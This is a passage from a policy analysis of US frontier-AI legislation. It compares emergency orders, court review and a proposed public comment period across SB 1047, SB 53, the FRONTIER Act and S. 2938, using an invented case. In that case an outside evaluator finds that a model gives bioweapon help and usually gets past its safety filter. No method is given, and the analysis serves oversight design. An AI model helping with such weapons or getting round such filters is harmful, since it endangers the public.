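The Senate negotiators' September draft appears closer to the FRONTIER Act, because in Stan's account companies would go to court after the government had blocked a release. It is unclear from that account whether the company would get an agency hearing or how closely a judge would examine the decision. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving congressional staff feedback on the draft, which the senators had not published. The companies and groups could influence the hearing rules before the public had read them.

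The SAFE AI Act outline of November 2026 has even less detail. It proposes emergency authority over dangerous models but does not specify who would issue an order or who could contest it, so the sponsors could still add a public hearing or a right for outsiders to submit evidence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than his company's October draft. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build its successor. A fixed wait would avoid disputes over whether a particular model was imminently dangerous, though developers and officials could still disagree about whether it was "much stronger".

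Under the licensing proposals, refusing a licence would be an ordinary agency decision. The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley outline contains no appeal procedure, but under the Administrative Procedure Act a company could generally still challenge a refusal in federal court unless Congress ruled that out. The same rule would generally have applied to a prohibition under Romney's bill. A company seeking a licence would be in a weaker practical position than one facing an emergency order, because its model would normally stay off the market during the challenge.

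### Agency orders or court orders

The table compares the four proposals that are specific enough to show who would act first.

| | FRONTIER Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Anthropic's October draft | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the model | Secretary of Commerce | California judge | Federal judge in Washington | Federal government |
| Who must go to court | Developer, after a final order | Attorney General | Commerce Department | Developer |
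| Deference to officials | Substantial | Little, apart from the presumption of public harm | None | Not settled |
| Can outsiders take part? | No clear right | With the judge's permission | Probably with the judge's permission | Not settled |

Mowshowitz argues that the government must be able to stop a model first and litigate afterwards, because some AI disasters could not be reversed. He adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information inside the company. If so, officials might have good reason to worry well before they could prove their case to a sceptical judge. This argument is strongest for a model that is already helping with an attack, or one whose weights the developer is about to publish.

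The June export controls are the best evidence for the other side. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* criticized the controls for resting on the "non-public, unexplained concerns" of a few officials. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* suggests that such improvised interventions show the need for a regulatory system. A Secretary who had to persuade a judge would find it harder to use a safety power against a political enemy. Mowshowitz also takes that danger seriously, but thinks a formal order that a developer could quickly challenge would be better than the June controls.

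Hearings and court review do little about threats to issue an order. A developer that expects an order may quietly delay a release, as OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration. If officials never issue an order, there is nothing to publish and probably nothing for a judge to review.

Court review is more open than an agency hearing. Federal court hearings and filings are normally public, and a judge decides whether to seal trade secrets or dangerous technical details. Journalists can ask the judge to unseal a document, and researchers can ask to file a brief. They have no right to an answer, but the judge has no stake in defending the original decision.

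The provisional remedy in Anthropic's June framework would combine the advantages of both routes. Congress could let the Secretary stop a model immediately but make the order lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge found good reason to extend it. The judge would decide only whether the evidence justified keeping the model suspended while the full case continued. The FRONTIER Act already provides most of what this requires, including written reasons, access to the evidence and a designated court. The main change would be to let that court review the order before day 45.

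## One safety finding followed through four procedures

In this invented case, a very large developer plans to release a new model on March 31. On March 1, an outside evaluator it hired reports that the model gives material help towards making a biological weapon and that the safeguards are inadequate. In tests, people with some biology training got expert-level advice that they could not find in public sources, and the evaluator usually got past the filter meant to block such questions. So far the developer has only trained and tested the model.

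The comparison uses the enrolled text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024); SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025); the July FRONTIER Act text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office; and S. 2938 as introduced in the U.S. Congress. Only SB 53 is law, but the comparison treats all four as in force and fully staffed. For the FRONTIER Act, it also treats the evaluator as the developer's licensed IVO and the finding as part of a regular assessment report.

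| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required: who must be told | Attorney General, in a compliance statement by April 30 | No official | Under Secretary on March 1; Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if the IVO decides the risk is imminent | No official, unless the Energy Department asks |
| Required: who must act by March 31 | Developer must take reasonable care to add safeguards | Developer must follow its own framework | Developer answers by March 15, IVO gives its opinion by March 22, developer files its report by March 31 | Developer must take part in testing and supply what the department requests |
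| Can the release go ahead on March 31? | Not if the risk is unreasonable | Yes, unless the framework forbids it | Yes, unless the Secretary issues an order | Yes, if the developer is taking part |
| Required: what the public can read | Redacted safety protocol | Summary of the developer's risk assessments, by March 31 | Redacted IVO report and transparency report, by March 31 | Nothing |
| Who can object formally | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court, over a broken framework or a misleading statement | Secretary, by emergency order; attorneys general, over missed duties or redactions | No one outside the government |
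| Left to discretion | Whether the Attorney General sues or publishes a whistleblower's complaint | Whether the developer changes its framework; whether the Attorney General sues | Whether the developer fixes the safeguards; whether officials order another assessment or stop the model | What the department asks for, tests and recommends |

### What happens before March 31

SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases is the strictest of the four rules, and it would also stop the developer's engineers from using the model for ordinary work. But the developer first decides whether the risk is unreasonable, and the state might hear nothing until it receives the compliance statement a month after the release. The statement must give the outcome of the developer's assessment, so a developer that rejected the evaluator's finding might leave it out.

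The developer might have to tell the Attorney General by March 4 if the evaluator's success against the filter counts as a critical failure of technical controls. But a planned test may not count as an incident. The state is more likely to hear from the evaluator, because SB 1047 protects contractors who report a danger. If the evaluator called on March 1, the Attorney General would have 30 days to seek an injunction. The developer must keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, which would help the state check the finding.

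Under SB 53, whether the developer may release the model depends mostly on what it has promised. If its framework rules out releasing a model this dangerous without stronger safeguards, the release would break the law. But the developer could remove that promise on March 30, release the model the next day, and publish the new framework and its reasons as late as April 29. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but SB 53 does not impose a general duty to do so.

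The public might still learn about the problem on March 31, because the transparency report must summarise the results of assessments made under the framework. If the developer hired the evaluator outside the framework, it could argue that the report did not have to include the finding. The developer would then risk violating the ban on misleading statements if it described the model as safe. A confidentiality agreement might also stop the evaluator from disclosing the finding, since SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees.

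Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO's opinion of the developer's response arrives at least nine days before the release, but an unfavourable opinion does not stop the release.

The IVO must also decide whether the risk is imminent. The developer could argue that it is not, because nobody outside the company can use the model yet. A fixed release date four weeks away is a good reason to reject that argument. The 72-hour limit runs from the IVO's decision, so an IVO that decides on March 1 must alert the Secretary by March 4. If it waits for the developer's plan and decides on March 22, it has until March 25, six days before the release.

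S. 2938 would apply to the finding only if the Energy Department asked for it. The department could request the evaluator's report as material it needs for the testing programme, and the developer could not lawfully release the model while refusing to provide it. If the developer released the model anyway, its fines would reach at least $31 million by the end of April 30. If the developer handed over the report, the department could recommend ways to contain the danger but could not require the developer to adopt them.

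S. 2938 also calls for classified assessments by independent third parties where feasible. If the evaluator had worked under that arrangement, the department would probably have received the finding, but the evaluator could not have told the public about it.

### If the facts were slightly different

California's SB 53 counts only "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon, while the federal FRONTIER Act counts any assistance that is "not publicly available". The advice in this example is therefore assumed to be both. If the model saved a beginner months of work without reaching expert level, its help could count as a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53.

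The developer might also point out that a competitor's model gives the same advice, but that would not help it under SB 53, which excludes only information available from a source other than a foundation model. The FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion, but the developer could argue that advice anyone can get from a competitor's chatbot is "publicly available" and so falls outside the definition to begin with. It is unclear from the text whether that argument would succeed.

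S. 2938 covers weaponisation by foreign adversaries, terrorist organisations and other adversaries of the US government. A lone poisoner with a private grudge does not clearly belong to any of these groups, although the department would probably test for biological risks anyway.

If the IVO had made the finding in a supplemental report instead, the developer would not have to publish it by March 31.

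### Adding a 30-day comment period

The next procedure adds an invented step to the FRONTIER Act. Once the developer publishes the redacted report, anyone may comment on it for 30 days. If the developer publishes on the last permitted day, March 31, comments close on April 30, which is day 60.

If the release does not wait, the model will have been public for a month by then. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check a commenter's evidence, propose stricter rules for every developer's framework, or urge the Secretary to stop the model. The Under Secretary could not rewrite the IVO's finding or, under the July text, order the developer to fix its safeguards. The corrective orders in Trahan's November revisions would be more useful than any of the three available actions.

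The comment period fits poorly with an early emergency order. The table shows what happens if the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 4, soon after an IVO referral, or on March 31, the day of the release. It assumes the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing, the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, and any final order comes the same day as the decision.

| Event | Order served March 4 | Order served March 31 |
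|---|---|---|
| Comments open | March 31 | March 31 |
| Hearing decision due | April 13 | May 10 |
| Provisional order lapses if no final order replaces it | April 18 | May 15 |
| Comments close | April 30 | April 30 |
| Final order ends unless renewed | July 12 | August 8 |
| Next regular IVO report due | September 1 | September 1 |
| Public version of that report due | October 1 | October 1 |

With the March 4 order, the Secretary has to decide before comments close whether to issue a final order. Commenters might not know that the model is suspended, because the Secretary does not have to publish a provisional order. With the March 31 order, the Secretary has ten days to read the comments before the hearing decision is due. The developer could remove those ten days by asking for a hearing at once, because the decision would then be due on April 30.

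Comments would be more useful for a renewal. Both final orders in the table end before the next regular IVO report is due, so comments received by April 30 could supply some of the fresh evidence or persuade the Under Secretary to order a new assessment in May or June.

The six-month cycle would give the IVO four months after the comment period, which is plenty of time to repeat its tests and take account of what commenters had found. But commenters might have to wait until October 1, seven months after the original finding, to see whether it had done so.

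Challenges to redactions would cause another timing problem. If a state attorney general objected to a redaction on March 31, the Under Secretary could take until April 30 to rule on it. Commenters would then spend the whole period working from the disputed version.

### The clauses a drafter would have to write

A sentence saying that the public may comment would not be enough. The drafter would need clauses on at least the following points.

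1. Which reports open a comment period. Covering only regular reports would miss a problem that the IVO raised in a supplemental one. A supplemental report could open a comment period once the developer had fixed the weakness, or after a fixed time.

2. What the developer posts. The redacted report should come with the developer's response and the IVO's opinion of it, both of which exist by March 22. Otherwise people would spend April commenting on safeguards that the developer had already replaced. The Under Secretary should also post everything on one public website and extend the deadline if a redaction review restores important text.

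3. Where dangerous details go, such as prompts that get past the new filter. Section 5 exempts "supporting materials" from public-records requests, but it is unclear whether that would cover a comment from an outsider. The clause should protect the dangerous part of a comment and leave the rest public.

4. Who answers. The IVO knows the tests best, but it would be judging criticism of its own work. The Under Secretary should publish the answer, after getting the IVO's technical views, by a fixed date such as May 30. Evidence of an imminent danger should go to the Secretary immediately.

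5. Whether release waits. If the developer had to wait for comments to close, the release would move from March 31 to April 30. Waiting for the Under Secretary's answer would move it to May 30. The bill's definition of "deploy" would work well here, because it covers sales to selected customers but not access given mainly for evaluation. The developer could keep using the model internally unless the clause said otherwise.

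6. What happens if someone ignores the procedure. Section 5 penalises developers only for breaking certain listed subsections. Putting the new duties in subsection (j), which covers publication and is already on the list, would avoid creating a rule with no penalty. The clause should also specify whether a commenter can sue if the Under Secretary does not answer.

Requiring release to wait until the comment period ends would give a company a reason to publish early. If it posted the report and the IVO's opinion on March 22, the comment period would end on April 21, delaying release by three weeks instead of a month. Without that requirement, the company would have little reason to publish before March 31.

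### For and against the comment period

The best reason for the comment period is that outsiders may show that the developer's fix does not work. Suppose the developer installs a new filter in March and the IVO approves it. The IVO had at most a week to judge the developer's plan, while hundreds of researchers could attack the filter throughout April. This argument holds only if the model is available to those researchers and they can test the weakness through ordinary use. If the IVO had instead found that the model's weights were easy to steal, outsiders would have much less to offer, because they cannot lawfully try to break into the company.

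The strongest objection is that a comment period might help attackers more than officials. It would draw attention to a model on public sale that can help someone make a biological weapon, and invite people to look for ways past its safeguards. Honest experts would lack the redacted details, but an attacker could ignore the report and try the model. The objection depends on the danger being biological and on the developer releasing the model before fixing it. It would be much weaker if, for example, the IVO had criticised the company's management. The FRONTIER Act would already require publication of the redacted report on March 31, so the comment period would only increase existing publicity.

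The March 31 release strengthens both arguments because it lets researchers test the safeguards and lets attackers exploit them. Delaying every release would protect the public during April, but most commenters would have no model to test, and a developer with an effective fix would lose a month for little benefit.

A better rule would delay release only if the IVO judged the developer's response inadequate in its March 22 opinion. The developer would then have to give vetted researchers access for evaluation until April 30. If the IVO approved the response, the release could go ahead and anyone could test the new safeguards. Because this rule would give the IVO's opinion much more weight, developers would have a stronger reason to hire a lenient IVO. Congress should therefore adopt the rule only if someone other than the developer assigns the IVO, as Trahan proposed in November.
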